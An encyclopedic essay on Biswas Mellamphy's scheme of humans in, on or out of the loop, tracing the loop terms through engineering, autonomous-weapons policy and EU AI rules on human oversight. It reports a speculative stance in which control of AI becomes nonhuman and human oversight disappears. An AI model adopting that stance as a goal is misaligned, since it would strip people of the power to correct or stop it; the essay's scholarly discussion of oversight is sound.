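# Humans in, on, or out of the loop: three stances on human priority in human–technology relations

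## The three stances and where they come from

Engineers use the phrases human in, on or out of the loop to describe a person's role in running a machine. The political theorist Nandita Biswas Mellamphy, of Western University in Canada, uses them more broadly to sort views of how humans should relate to technical systems, particularly artificial intelligence. The abstract of Biswas Mellamphy's 2019 talk, *Humans In, On, or Out Of the Loop?*, defines the stances by where control lies. Humans in the loop are in control, humans on the loop have some control, and control is nonhuman when humans are out of the loop.

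Human priority means any arrangement that ranks humans above nonhumans, either in who decides or in whose interests count. Human command over machines is clearly one such arrangement. The scheme raises the question of whether humans still have some priority when they give up command and join machines, animals and environments in partnerships where nobody is master, and whether that priority would be a fault.

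Biswas Mellamphy meant the scheme as a criticism. She argued that the dominant approach in AI ethics is "human-centered", and that its supporters treat human command as the only workable ethical answer to the problems AI poses. They adopt the first stance without examining the other two. Her own proposal is less clear, because she wrote that there are good reasons to reject this version of control, but also that critical and speculative alternatives could supplement current thinking, which would leave it in place. In her abstract, she did not choose between the second stance and the third.

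### The talk, the article and the essay

She gave the talk on 20 September 2019 in Mainz, Germany, at a symposium on the posthuman and the line between nature and culture. SoCuM (2019), the Johannes Gutenberg University research centre that hosted the event, put her in a session on responsibility and governance. The organisers wrote in the programme that humans could be displaced from their privileged position in two ways: by treating them as one kind of entity among many, or by regarding the age of humankind as already fading. Her second and third stances make much the same distinction.

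Nandita Biswas Mellamphy may have picked up the loop vocabulary from weapons policy, where people had argued for years over machines that select targets without a human decision. Her Western University staff page lists an April 2016 talk on "meaningful human control" and lethal automated weapons. Her Mainz abstract gives no source for the loop phrases.

She published the scheme in 2021 in "Humans 'in the Loop'?", an article in a special issue of the journal Nature and Culture that two of the symposium's organisers, Kornelia Engert and Christiane Schürkmann, introduced. The article presents the three positions as scenarios and words them differently from the talk. In the first scenario, humans are at the centre of command and control. In the second, humans and nonhumans share control; in the talk, she had said only that humans have some. In the third, human oversight is completely gone; in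 the talk, she had said that control is nonhuman.

These small changes alter what the stances claim. If humans have "some" control, the rest might lie with a machine, with chance or with nobody, whereas if they share control, something nonhuman holds the rest. The third stance changes more. Oversight is the power to watch a system and to correct, stop or replace it, and people can lose that power without anything else gaining control. For example, a probe that has passed out of radio contact may go on executing commands that people wrote years before. Nobody oversees it, but it would be odd to say that the probe has taken charge. The case she has in mind is an AI system that sets its own course, for which being outside human oversight and being in control are nearly the same.

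Most of the theory behind the scheme is in *Re-thinking "Human-centric" AI*, an essay published in the online journal EuropeNow in November of the same year. In it, Biswas Mellamphy (2021) presented humanism and two kinds of posthumanism as rival accounts of how humans relate to everything else. She used only one of the loop labels in the essay, saying that critical posthumanists place humans "on the loop" with nonhumans. The match between the other two labels and their theories comes from reading the essay alongside the talk, in which she tied the in-the-loop stance to strong anthropocentrism and named "critical and speculative" alternatives to it.

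She has since reworked the triad more than once. Her chapter on governing AI appeared in German in *Posthuman?*, a volume edited by three of the Mainz organisers (Cress, Murawska and Schlitte, 2023). In *Edge{s} of the “Anthropocene”*, Biswas Mellamphy (2023) set out three political outlooks: centring the human, de-centring the human, and rejecting the division between human and nonhuman. The last differs slightly from the original third stance, because the idea of nonhuman control still relies on that division. *Human, all too human?* (2024), which she co-wrote for The Anthropocene Review, applies the vocabulary of strong and weak anthropocentrism to stories about the environmental crisis and barely mentions machines.

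### Humanism and anthropocentrism

Humanism has meant many things, from Renaissance classical scholarship to secular ethics, but the EuropeNow essay uses the word in a narrower and unfavourable sense. On this account, humanists start from a theory of human nature in which humans have reason, autonomy and the ability to judge impartially and by universal rules. They infer that these capacities make humans moral and political agents, and that this status entitles humans to manage whatever lacks the capacities as a tool or a resource.

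Biswas Mellamphy takes much of this from the philosopher Val Plumwood, who in *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993) described Western thought as a network of paired opposites, such as mind and body, or human and animal. The upper member of each pair is treated as an end in itself and the lower as merely useful. Western thought has repeatedly placed women, slaves and colonised peoples on the lower side. This kind of human-centredness has therefore never put all humans at the centre, and critics object to it partly on behalf of the people it excludes.

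Anthropocentrism, or human-centredness, is a broader term than humanism, and its meaning varies. *Three Types of Anthropocentrism* (Mylius, 2018) distinguishes three senses. A way of thinking is perceptually anthropocentric if it draws on data from human sense organs, descriptively anthropocentric if it begins from or revolves around *Homo sapiens*, and normatively anthropocentric if it privileges *Homo sapiens*. Cataloguing birds by eye, for example, is perceptually anthropocentric but does not harm the birds. The argument over the three stances is about normative anthropocentrism.

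Within that kind, Biswas Mellamphy distinguishes two strengths. Strong anthropocentrism is the view that humans are rightly masters of nonhumans, which serve as means to human ends. Weak anthropocentrism is the special status that humans keep after they have given up mastery. (The environmental philosopher Bryan Norton had earlier used "weak anthropocentrism" in a different sense.) She leaves the weak form rather vague in the essay. In the 2024 article, she and her colleagues are more definite. They class a position as weakly anthropocentric if it still depends on humans willing and intending things. That test is very easy to meet, since anyone who gives people advice assumes that they can intend to follow it.

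### Two posthumanisms

Many people hear "posthumanism" as a forecast of the end of the species, or a wish for it, and popular usage encourages this reading. In *Critical Posthumanism Now*, the cultural theorist Herbrechter (2025) described an "ambient" posthumanism that circulates through news, images and speculation about technology, is either gloomy or euphoric, and often mixes science fact with science fiction. Scholars have not settled the vocabulary either. *Rethinking the Human in a Multispecies World*, the introduction to the special feature that included the EuropeNow essay, lists "posthuman", "transhuman", "more-than-human" and several similar words and finds that all of them have lacked clear definitions. Biswas Mellamphy defines posthumanism as the activity of questioning the boundaries that supposedly separate the human from the nonhuman, and she divides it into two kinds.

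Critical posthumanism rejects human mastery and treats humans as beings formed together with animals, machines and environments. The "post" refers to humanism. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, set out the reasoning of critical posthumanism's best-known defenders, among them the literary scholar Katherine Hayles. She argues that technology has helped to form human nature for as long as there have been humans, a process she calls technogenesis. Roden combines this with the claim by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that thinking can include things outside the skull. A person working through a long calculation on paper uses the marks to keep track of numbers. Clark and Chalmers count the marks as part of the thinking because nobody would hesitate to call the same process part of the thinking if it went on inside the skull.

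If these claims are right, nobody creates technology independently of its influence, and it begins to look inaccurate to describe humans as masters with separate tools. For Hayles, the idea of the human as a self-sufficient agent exercising free choice is ending. In her view, it fitted, at best, people with the wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way.

The second stance, on the loop, draws on this body of theory. Biswas Mellamphy writes that humans and nonhumans evolve together and jointly produce the conditions they share. She quotes the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who describes life as an alliance that cuts across species. In this stance, a relational alliance is a partnership of humans and nonhumans in which the relation shapes every partner and none is master. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, notes that critical posthumanists stress the entanglement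 of humans and nonhumans and tend to favour "flat" ontologies, which are accounts of what exists that place no kind of being above the rest. Biswas Mellamphy is less sure that their accounts are completely flat, and holds that a weak anthropocentrism remains.

To argue against human privilege, a critical posthumanist needs more than the fact that humans and technology are entangled. Synthetic Zero's *An excellent and compact outline of some differences between posthumanism and transhumanism* (2014) reproduces a passage in which Roden observes that Kant and Hegel, whom he counts as arch-humanists, already explained things by functions, wholes or relations. He adds that one can accept that technology helps to constitute the human subject and still give that subject a distinctive moral status.

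In 2021, Biswas Mellamphy described posthumanist thinking about AI as relatively absent from discussions at the time. That has changed since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A more recent article, *Humanism strikes back?*, criticizes posthumanist scholars for welcoming AI too warmly as a force that unsettles humanist ideas.

Speculative posthumanism concerns possible successors to humans, so the "post" here refers to humans themselves. Roden was using the label by 2010, though Biswas Mellamphy, who builds on his work, presents it as her own name for a third kind of thinking. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) stated the position as a claim about possibility, namely that people alive now could have descendants who, after a history of technical alteration, are no longer human. These descendants would include artificial intelligences, synthetic life-forms and uploaded minds as well as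 biological offspring.

The claim does not imply that such a future would be good or bad. Posthumans might have abilities that humans have no concepts for and lack others that humans prize, and humans might have no fair way to compare the two kinds of life. Roden got the idea partly from the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that machines capable of making still more intelligent machines would end human dominion over the planet. Roden's claim is weaker and does not depend on such a runaway process.

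Biswas Mellamphy takes speculative posthumanism further than Roden's definition allows. In her essay, it would displace humans from command and entail "the phasing out of humans and human-centered perspectives altogether". That sounds like a programme, or at least an outlook that someone might adopt. Elsewhere in the essay it is closer to an exercise in imagining how people would conceive of being governed by AIs that had outgrown them. The out-of-the-loop stance can therefore mean either that control ought to become nonhuman or only that it might, and evidence that it might does not show that it ought to.

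### Why transhumanism is something else

Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to alter human nature where this is likely to give most individuals better lives. Roden's examples include drugs that improve learning and memory, and implants that might one day connect brains to computers. Transhumanism is an ethical programme, whereas speculative posthumanism is a claim about what could happen. Transhumanists judge the results by values that any liberal humanist would recognise, such as personal autonomy. Roden objects that the technologies they favour might produce beings to whom those values do not apply, and that transhumanists can neither responsibly ignore that outcome nor assess it.

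Critical posthumanists keep their distance from transhumanism for other reasons. Herbrechter says they do not share the excitement over mind-uploading, enhancement and the replacement of humans by AI, and want to study how the figure of the posthuman became so popular. Biswas Mellamphy cites critics who see transhumanism as a triumphant break with the animal and an alliance with big capital. According to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, social theorists largely dismiss transhumanism as uncritical, yet its perspective dominates much of the literature on computing and AI.

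Transhumanism leaves open who should be in control, so it is not a fourth stance. An enhanced human who commands machines, for example, is still a human in the loop.

### How the stances, theories and degrees of control line up

Put together, the Mainz abstract, the article's abstract and the essay give the following scheme.

| Stance | Who has control | Theory behind it | Anthropocentrism |
|---|---|---|---|
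| Human in the loop | Humans command | Humanism | Strong |
| Human on the loop | Humans and nonhumans share control | Critical posthumanism | Weak |
| Human out of the loop | Control is nonhuman | Speculative posthumanism | None |

Biswas Mellamphy pairs each arrangement with a theory that would justify it in principle, but people can choose an arrangement without holding the theory in its row of the table. An engineer might insist on human command over a medical AI because the software makes mistakes, without any view about the dignity of reason. A pilot can share control with an autopilot without ever having heard of Braidotti.

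### Deciding and counting

Human priority concerns both who or what decides what happens and whose interests the outcome is meant to serve. Either part can be present without the other. An airbag fires with no human decision, since a crash leaves no time for one, yet it serves only people. If a ranger works a sluice by hand for the sake of the fish, a person decides everything but the fish benefit.

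The 2019 definitions of the stances are only about who decides, while some definitions of anthropocentrism are only about whose interests count. Battaglia, who defends anthropocentrism, provisionally defines it as the view that only human interests matter morally, and that nonhuman interests matter only if they affect humans. By that definition the airbag is thoroughly anthropocentric and the ranger is not, but the reverse is true if we judge by who decides. Strong anthropocentrism covers both questions, since it makes humans the masters and treats nonhumans as means to human ends.

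The old texts that Biswas Mellamphy discusses already separate the question of whose good counts from the question of who decides. Aristotle, in a passage she takes from Plumwood, reserves all decisions for humans, arguing that tame animals are better off under human rule because it preserves them. Jeremy Bentham argued that beings without reason deserve protection because they share the capacity for sentience. His argument widens the circle of those who count but gives animals no part in decisions. Biswas Mellamphy thinks such reforms remain human-centred because humans still measure other beings by their likeness to themselves. Doris Schweitzer reached a related result about law in the same issue of Nature and Culture. She found that animal rights, rights of nature and robot rights do not necessarily challenge the anthropocentrism of law and can put humans back at the centre.

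The difference between who decides and whose interests count matters most for the last row of the table. Machines could take over control and still serve people, as the airbag does on a small scale. Humans would then lose priority in decisions, but their interests would still come first. Biswas Mellamphy's version of speculative posthumanism goes further and separates control from human-centred values as well. Shared control also leaves open whose interests come first. A farmer and an irrigation system might decide together how much water to take from a river, and take all of it for the crops, or the farmer might keep a veto and use it to protect the river.

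## What the loop terms mean in engineering, weapons policy and AI guidelines

Engineers first used the loop phrases decades before Biswas Mellamphy's scheme. They were thinking about feedback loops, in which a machine or a person keeps some quantity close to a target, not about ethics.

A helmsman steering a ship by compass works in such a loop. Suppose the captain has ordered a heading of 40 degrees. The helmsman reads 30 degrees on the compass, compares it with the order and finds an error of 10 degrees. He or she turns the wheel to reduce the error, then reads the compass again. Every feedback loop has these steps: measure, compare with a target, act, and measure again.

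How well the loop works depends largely on how strongly the helmsman reacts to an error, which engineers call the gain. If each correction moves the heading by half the error, the ship goes from 30 to 35, then to 37.5, and closes in on 40. If each correction is one and a half times the error, the ship swings to 45, back to 37.5 and out to 41.25, but it still settles. At two and a half times the error, the swings grow, from 55 to 17.5 to 73.75. In general, a gain of k multiplies the error by (1 − k) at each step, so the error dies away only if k lies between 0 and 2. (Real ships also respond late, which makes it easier to overcorrect.)

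A person can fill several roles in this arrangement. A sailor who calls out the compass readings serves as the sensor, the helmsman compares and acts, and the captain sets the target. If an autopilot takes over the measuring, comparing and steering, an officer on the bridge may only have to watch it, occasionally give it a new heading, or switch it off. Engineers call this supervisory control. The officer runs a second, slower loop around the autopilot's and measures how well the autopilot is doing.

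In the plainest engineering usage, a human in the loop is a person who must act for the system to proceed, like the helmsman. A human on the loop supervises a running system and can intervene, like the officer. If the officer goes below and nobody takes over the watch, the ship is running with humans out of the loop, although someone still chose its destination. Actual usage has been much less consistent.

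### From missile control to machine learning

In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the terms by searching the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand. They had noticed that developers and industrial partners used the terms rather indiscriminately and wanted to know what the terms meant. Their dates are for the earliest uses they found in print, so engineers may well have used the terms earlier.

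Most early uses of the loop terms concerned missiles. In 1954, when engineers wanted to make missile fire control more precise and stable, H. P. Birmingham and F. V. Taylor published a design philosophy for control systems that include people. They saw that human operators adapt to a badly designed system by changing how they react until it more or less works. This is convenient for the designer, but it also means that an equation describing a person's behaviour in one loop may be quite wrong for another.

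Birmingham and Taylor's remedy was to ask as little of the operator as possible. They wrote that a system performs best when the operator's task is mathematically "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". An amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed number, so a helmsman acting like one would respond to every 10-degree error with the same turn of the wheel. Anderson and Fort read Birmingham as wanting mechanical parts to replace people wherever feasible, except where safety required a person to watch the machine anyway. That person might as well take over the work of any part they could outperform.

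The ideas of the operator as component and as monitor therefore both existed in 1954, but Birmingham and Taylor thought of the component as the one in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" first appears in a 1958 progress report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, in a piece on target tracking by Birmingham and colleagues. Engineers had probably used something like it in conversation since the 1940s, because a 1948 textbook already refers to "components in the loop".

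By 1963, "man out of the loop" was a catch phrase, according to Joseph Shea, the manager of the Apollo programme. Shea thought the question was often one of semantics, and preferred to ask which tasks suited a person and which suited a machine. He admitted he had feared for a while that Apollo might be one of the last battlefields in a human struggle against "the encroachment of machines".

"Human on the loop" appeared much later. The earliest example that Anderson and Fort found is in a 2000 paper about a virtual museum whose visitors felt the exhibits through touch-feedback devices. Software had to keep the control loop stable despite the visitors' unpredictable hand movements. The "on" seems to come from hands-on contact with the surface of the objects, since nobody was supervising anything. In 2011, researchers working on drones used the phrase for a person who monitors mission planning,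 which is close to the usual sense now. A year later, another group used it for people who actively guided such planning.

The older phrases also changed meaning. By the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers were using "human in the loop" for a person who trains an algorithm, and other writers used it for anybody involved in a computer system. "Out of the loop" came to describe a lack of attention as well as a lack of authority. In 2018, researchers on automated driving proposed that drivers are out of the loop whenever they are not monitoring the driving situation, even if they are physically in control of the car. This definition would seem to include drivers who daydream in ordinary cars.

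### Weapons policy

In weapons policy, the terms describe a person's role in the use of force. *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch's case against "killer robots", divides robotic weapons into three classes. Human-in-the-loop weapons can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons can select and attack targets by themselves, but "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Human-out-of-the-loop weapons can do both "without any human input or interaction".

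A weapon's class depends on its supervision as well as its design. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that it is effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon. For example, a weapon would probably count as fully autonomous if its operator had only two seconds to veto each of a hundred targets.

*Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), matches the US military's terms to the loop terms. The military calls a human-on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". Its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers both out-of-the-loop weapons and supervised ones, so the Pentagon can class a weapon as autonomous even when a person is watching it and can switch it off.

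The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the department had kept this phrase from the previous version and that it had long been central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities when it revised the directive.

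The complaint seems fair, at least for anyone who wants to know the person's place in the loop. The department applies the same sentence to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the appropriate level of judgment cannot always be a human command for every shot. A commander who decides where and when to launch a weapon has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if nobody watches what the weapon does next.

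States have struggled with the same question in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first had to define such a weapon. Its draft of December 2025 describes one as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks (CCW GGE, 2025). Under the draft, a weapon can still fit this description if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

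That addition helps with an objection that T. X. Hammes, a writer on military affairs, raised in 2020. Hammes pointed out that people design, build, position and program every such weapon, so a definition that requires an absence of human input fits none of them. The draft avoids this problem because its definition depends only on whether someone intervenes in identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

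The group later reworded the description. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair explained that delegates understood the new version to cover what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair added that if the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves. If they have named only a class of target, such as tanks, and the system works out which objects to attack, the weapon can still count as autonomous.

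Delegates also tried to spell out what human control involves. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty listed the components in the draft:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether legal and ethical requirements are met;
- limits on matters such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
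- an assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission parameters;
- a means of deactivating or neutralising the weapon.

None of these puts a person in the loop for each shot. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the text should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control".

Docherty had also urged delegates to attach the word "human" to "control" as well as to "judgment". Afterwards the chair and Turkey's delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", so they may not have taken the advice. If they didn't, the wording leaves it slightly unclear whose control the weapon needs. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) still describes the final report as affirming human control and judgment.

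The organisation was unhappier that delegates dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. These properties matter for supervision because an operator who cannot predict or explain what a weapon will do has little basis for deciding when to override it.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Because the convention works by consensus, opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The member states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year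 discussion of nonbinding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the laws of war, but wanted each state to decide what form the control takes. The dispute is therefore more about whether international law should specify how humans control autonomous weapons than about whether they should control them. How much control humans have today is not entirely clear. NPR reported that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely, whereas Human Rights Watch pointed to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

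### The EU expert group's definitions

In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence defines humans as in the loop if they can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. They are on the loop if they can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. The EU later wrote human oversight into Article 14 of its AI Act.

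The group added a broader position, human in command, which it defined as the ability to "oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and to choose "when and how to use the system" in a given case.

These definitions differ from those used in weapons policy. Under the EU group's definition, someone who can intervene at every step but never has to is in the loop. Human Rights Watch would describe the same person as on the loop, because the system continues without a command. The EU group's human on the loop also takes part in the design, which an officer supervising a missile battery is not expected to do.

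Anderson and Fort think that "in command" is too general to be much use. They argue that it is hard to design a complex system around such a broad idea, and that the power to shut an AI down is less reassuring than it sounds. If a manufacturer has built an AI deep into a production line, the managers cannot deal with every problem by switching the AI off.

### Component and overseer

Anderson and Fort's main argument is that all this confusion arises because people who use the loop terms have inherited two opposite ideas of the human. They treat the human both as a component that engineers should simplify and, where possible, replace, and as an overseer who controls the system from outside.

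Engineers describe a person's role according to how far automation has progressed. Where machines cannot yet do a task, engineers describe the person as overseeing or controlling the system. Once a machine can do the task, they begin to measure the person as a component, and perhaps as an inefficient one. Anderson and Fort worry that the terms therefore indicate little more than how dispensable people have become, and that an overseer is just somebody engineers have not yet managed to replace.

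They call it a logical contradiction to keep removing humans from automated systems while trying to work out an ethics of how humans should relate to those systems. If we succeed in removing ourselves, they ask, why would we need an ethics? Lifts show why we still would. Building owners got rid of lift operators long ago, but lifts can still injure passengers, so somebody has to decide how safe they should be.

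Engineers can also take people out of one role and keep them in another without contradiction. Birmingham and Taylor treated monitoring a system as separate from being part of it. Anderson and Fort's finding looks more like a conflict of aims, which becomes serious if engineers want to automate the monitoring as well. Some may want to, since a 2020 paper that Anderson and Fort cite suggests that the goal of engineering is to remove humans from automated systems entirely.

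Mihály Héder, who has criticised AI ethics guidelines, makes a stronger version of the argument. People want AI systems to act autonomously, but they also want control over harmful consequences that they cannot foresee. These wishes do conflict, because the owners of an autonomous system have to stop checking every step to get much benefit from it, and unforeseen harm is most likely to slip through in the steps nobody checks.

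### Latour and the participation scale

Anderson and Fort look for a solution in the work of Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and sociologist of science. Latour argued that a hammer looks like a complete and neutral tool only because we have forgotten what is "folded" into it, including the minerals, the tree that supplied the handle, the smelters and the factories. He thought ethics should slow people down and remind them of these intermediaries, so that people stop treating the intermediaries as mere means.

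Anderson and Fort extend the idea to people. When an operator counts only as a component, the human being is "folded up", and their working relations and purposes are no longer visible. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) makes the related argument that hiding the human thinking behind AI limits anyone's ability to centre humans in engineering. Latour goes further than either paper. He wanted people to remember trees and ore as well as workers, which brings him close to critical posthumanism. Anderson and Fort suggest that others could add categories for such things, but their proposed scale rates only humans.

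The IGP scale rates each group of people by its part in the community that produces a technology. It has three categories (inclusion, guidance and persistence), with three levels in each.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Replaceable: the community thinks anyone else would do | Experienced: the community sees the person as experienced in several activities | Unique: the community develops the technology around the person's skills and life |
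| Guidance | Tester: the system merely registers the person's use | Trainer: the community acts on the person's suggestions | Designer: the person designs complex parts with others |
| Persistence | Brief: the person contributes to one phase | Sustained: the person contributes until the community reaches its goals | Evolving: the contribution carries over into other communities |

The lowest rating is IGP111 and the highest is IGP333. In the example of a self-driving car, the algorithm developers rate between IGP222 and IGP233. Remote assistance drivers, who advise the car in complicated situations, rate IGP222 or IGP223 because the car follows their suggestions directly. Car owners rate IGP121. Anyone can be an owner, and owners have some chance to give input, but they take no sustained part in developing the system. Safety drivers, who sit in the car and can press a red button to stop it,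 rate only IGP112 or IGP113.

Anderson and Fort use the safety drivers to criticise the EU group. They say these drivers are in command by the group's definition, since they can shut the system down, but their low rating shows that they are not really in command. This criticism is a little unfair, because a human in command, in the EU group's sense, also oversees the system's effects on society and decides when and how to use it. A safety driver does neither, and is on the loop in the ordinary engineering sense.

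The scale helps with the component half of the problem. A company that rated its workers honestly would have to notice which of them it regards as interchangeable, and Anderson and Fort care more about that kind of reflection than about the exact numbers. Their claim that the scale also covers oversight is doubtful. If the company took the red button away, the passengers would be in more danger, but the safety driver's rating would stay the same because guidance is already at its lowest level and the other two categories have nothing to do with stopping a car. A developer who left the company last year might also keep a high rating without being able to stop any of the vehicles.

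Persistence is also a problem. Anderson and Fort allow that people who do small data tasks for a machine-learning project could reach level 3, because developers may reuse the dataset in later projects. But such a worker may have spent one afternoon on the tasks and heard nothing since. Only the product of the work persists, and the worker is as folded up as before.

Participation also doesn't guarantee good results. The engineers who design a weapon might all rate IGP333. Anderson and Fort answer in a footnote that a broad enough rating would capture the community's relation to the people it harms, but this works only if the rater chooses to include those people. The scale therefore seems most useful for helping establish who takes part in making a technology, as a supplement to asking who can stop it.

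### Supervisors and partners

Biswas Mellamphy's stances add another set of meanings to terms that already had several. For her, humans in the loop are in command, whereas Birmingham and Taylor's operator was in the loop as a part, ideally a very simple one. Many people are still in the loop in this second sense. Workers have very little command, for example, when they must approve each item a machine proposes, at the machine's pace and under rules that someone else wrote.

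The meanings of "out of the loop" also differ. When the ship's bridge is empty, an engineer would say the officer is out of the loop. But humans have not lost control in any deep sense, because people chose the destination and the officer can return and take the wheel.

The most important difference concerns humans on the loop. In engineering, a human on the loop is still in charge, however much of the work the machine does. For example, an officer who supervises an automatic missile battery can override it, but not the other way round, and people decided what the battery is for. Biswas Mellamphy's human on the loop is a partner who shares control with the machine. By her definitions, the officer is a human in the loop, a commander who has delegated most of the work.

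Her partner is harder to match in the engineering literature. The closest match may be the adaptable operator of 1954, who adjusts to the machine as it responds, so that neither makes much sense without the other. But Birmingham and Taylor saw this adjustment as something that better design should remove, and the operator was performing a task set by other people.

Reading policy documents through Biswas Mellamphy's scheme could easily lead to misunderstanding. A defence ministry that asks for a human on the loop wants a supervisor who can veto the machine's actions, and has not conceded that humans and machines are partners. Likewise, a posthumanist who recommends the on-the-loop stance has not said who, if anyone, could switch the machine off.

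## In the loop: the case for human command and the case against it

People who want humans to command AI systems disagree about whether a person must approve every decision or whether a supervisor who can stop the system is enough. Both arrangements keep humans in the loop in Biswas Mellamphy's sense.

### Why humans should command

One argument for human command is based on responsibility. When a decision harms somebody, someone should have to answer for it by giving reasons, accepting blame and perhaps paying compensation or going to prison. Only humans, and organisations that humans run, can do this. It is also unfair to blame people for things they could not have prevented. So for anyone to answer for what an AI system does, some human needs to control it.

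"Humans, not robots, are responsible agents" is one of the Principles of Robotics, which came out of a 2010 meeting of British research councils, industry leaders and policy experts. *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (Estrada, 2020) criticises this rule and the work of Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who attended the meeting. Bryson has warned that citizens might blame a robot for needless deaths in a war when they should blame a politician. She also thinks companies might shift their tax and legal liabilities onto machines that count as legal persons but have hardly any money. Estrada replies that Bryson cites no case in which anyone has used a humanlike robot to escape liability. Still, suing a machine with no money would be useless, whether or not a company has tried this yet.

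The argument from responsibility supports less command than people sometimes think. Responsibility requires human control somewhere, but that control can come early, when someone decides to build or release something. Dog owners may have to pay for a bite they did not order, and a company that makes faulty brakes is liable even though it has no say in when drivers press the pedal. The case for a live supervisor is stronger when a system may behave in ways its makers could not foresee, because their early control then covers less of what it does.

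A second argument for human command is that someone who loses a benefit or a job deserves an answer from a person who can understand the complaint and change the outcome. Software can give reasons, and they may be more accurate than an official's, but a claimant who says that the rule does not fit her case needs somebody with the authority to make an exception. An official who merely reads the computer's reasons aloud does not provide the kind of answer this argument calls for.

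The third argument, from Boddington's *AI and moral thinking* (2020), is that humans should never relinquish their moral agency to machines. Moral agency is the capacity to judge what is right and act on it, and computers are tools that people should ideally use to strengthen it. Biswas Mellamphy quotes Boddington as an example of strong anthropocentrism, but Boddington also describes human moral agency as "incredibly unreliable". Other people can dupe us, and an AI might understand us well enough to manipulate our emotions.

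Boddington also suspects that people who want to programme human ethics into machines tacitly assume that humans have made moral progress. If engineers had done this in 1800, they would probably have built in some views about women and slavery that they considered enlightened. She would rather ask how people and AI can work together in ways that improve moral agency. On this view, people should keep command partly because their values are unfinished and someone has to keep correcting them.

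But strengthening agency can conflict with keeping command. A nurse who lets software check every dose gives up a little discretion but may gain time to find out what patients want. Boddington's argument would count against the software only if the nurse stopped thinking about the doses altogether or could no longer object to one that looked wrong.

### Human primacy in EU policy

The EU's High-Level Expert Group defined both the loop terms and human-centred AI in its 2019 guidelines. *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Krištofík, 2026) quotes the main passages on human-centred AI. In one, the human being enjoys "a unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. The glossary repeats the unique and inalienable status but omits the primacy. It adds that human-centred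 AI entails considering the natural environment and other living beings "that are part of the human ecosystem".

The missing word matters because a unique status need not be a higher one. A football referee has a unique status, but the referee's interests don't count for more than the players'. The EU's Joint Research Centre later compared definitions from European and international documents and picked the glossary version as the most useful for policymaking. That version is milder than the other passage, but it still describes other living beings as parts of a human ecosystem.

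Neither version explains why humans should be in control. Babies have full moral status but aren't in charge of anything, and airline passengers let an autopilot fly them because their lives matter. Human status supports human command only if we also assume that command protects people. The group treated meaningful human choice as part of human-centred design, so it evidently believed something like this.

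The EU adopted the term "human-centric" in its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act aims to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while supporting innovation and protecting health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including environmental protection. The article does not define "human-centric", and an engineer could not tell from Article 1 alone whether a particular machine needs a supervisor.

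### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is more practical. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that employers use for hiring and those that banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. The provider must either build in the means of oversight or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

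- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

In engineering terms, this mostly puts a human on the loop, since the system can normally carry on if the overseer does nothing. Lawmakers went further for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it separately, which puts two humans in the loop. However, if EU or national law treats this check as disproportionate, it need not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false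 match could do the most damage.

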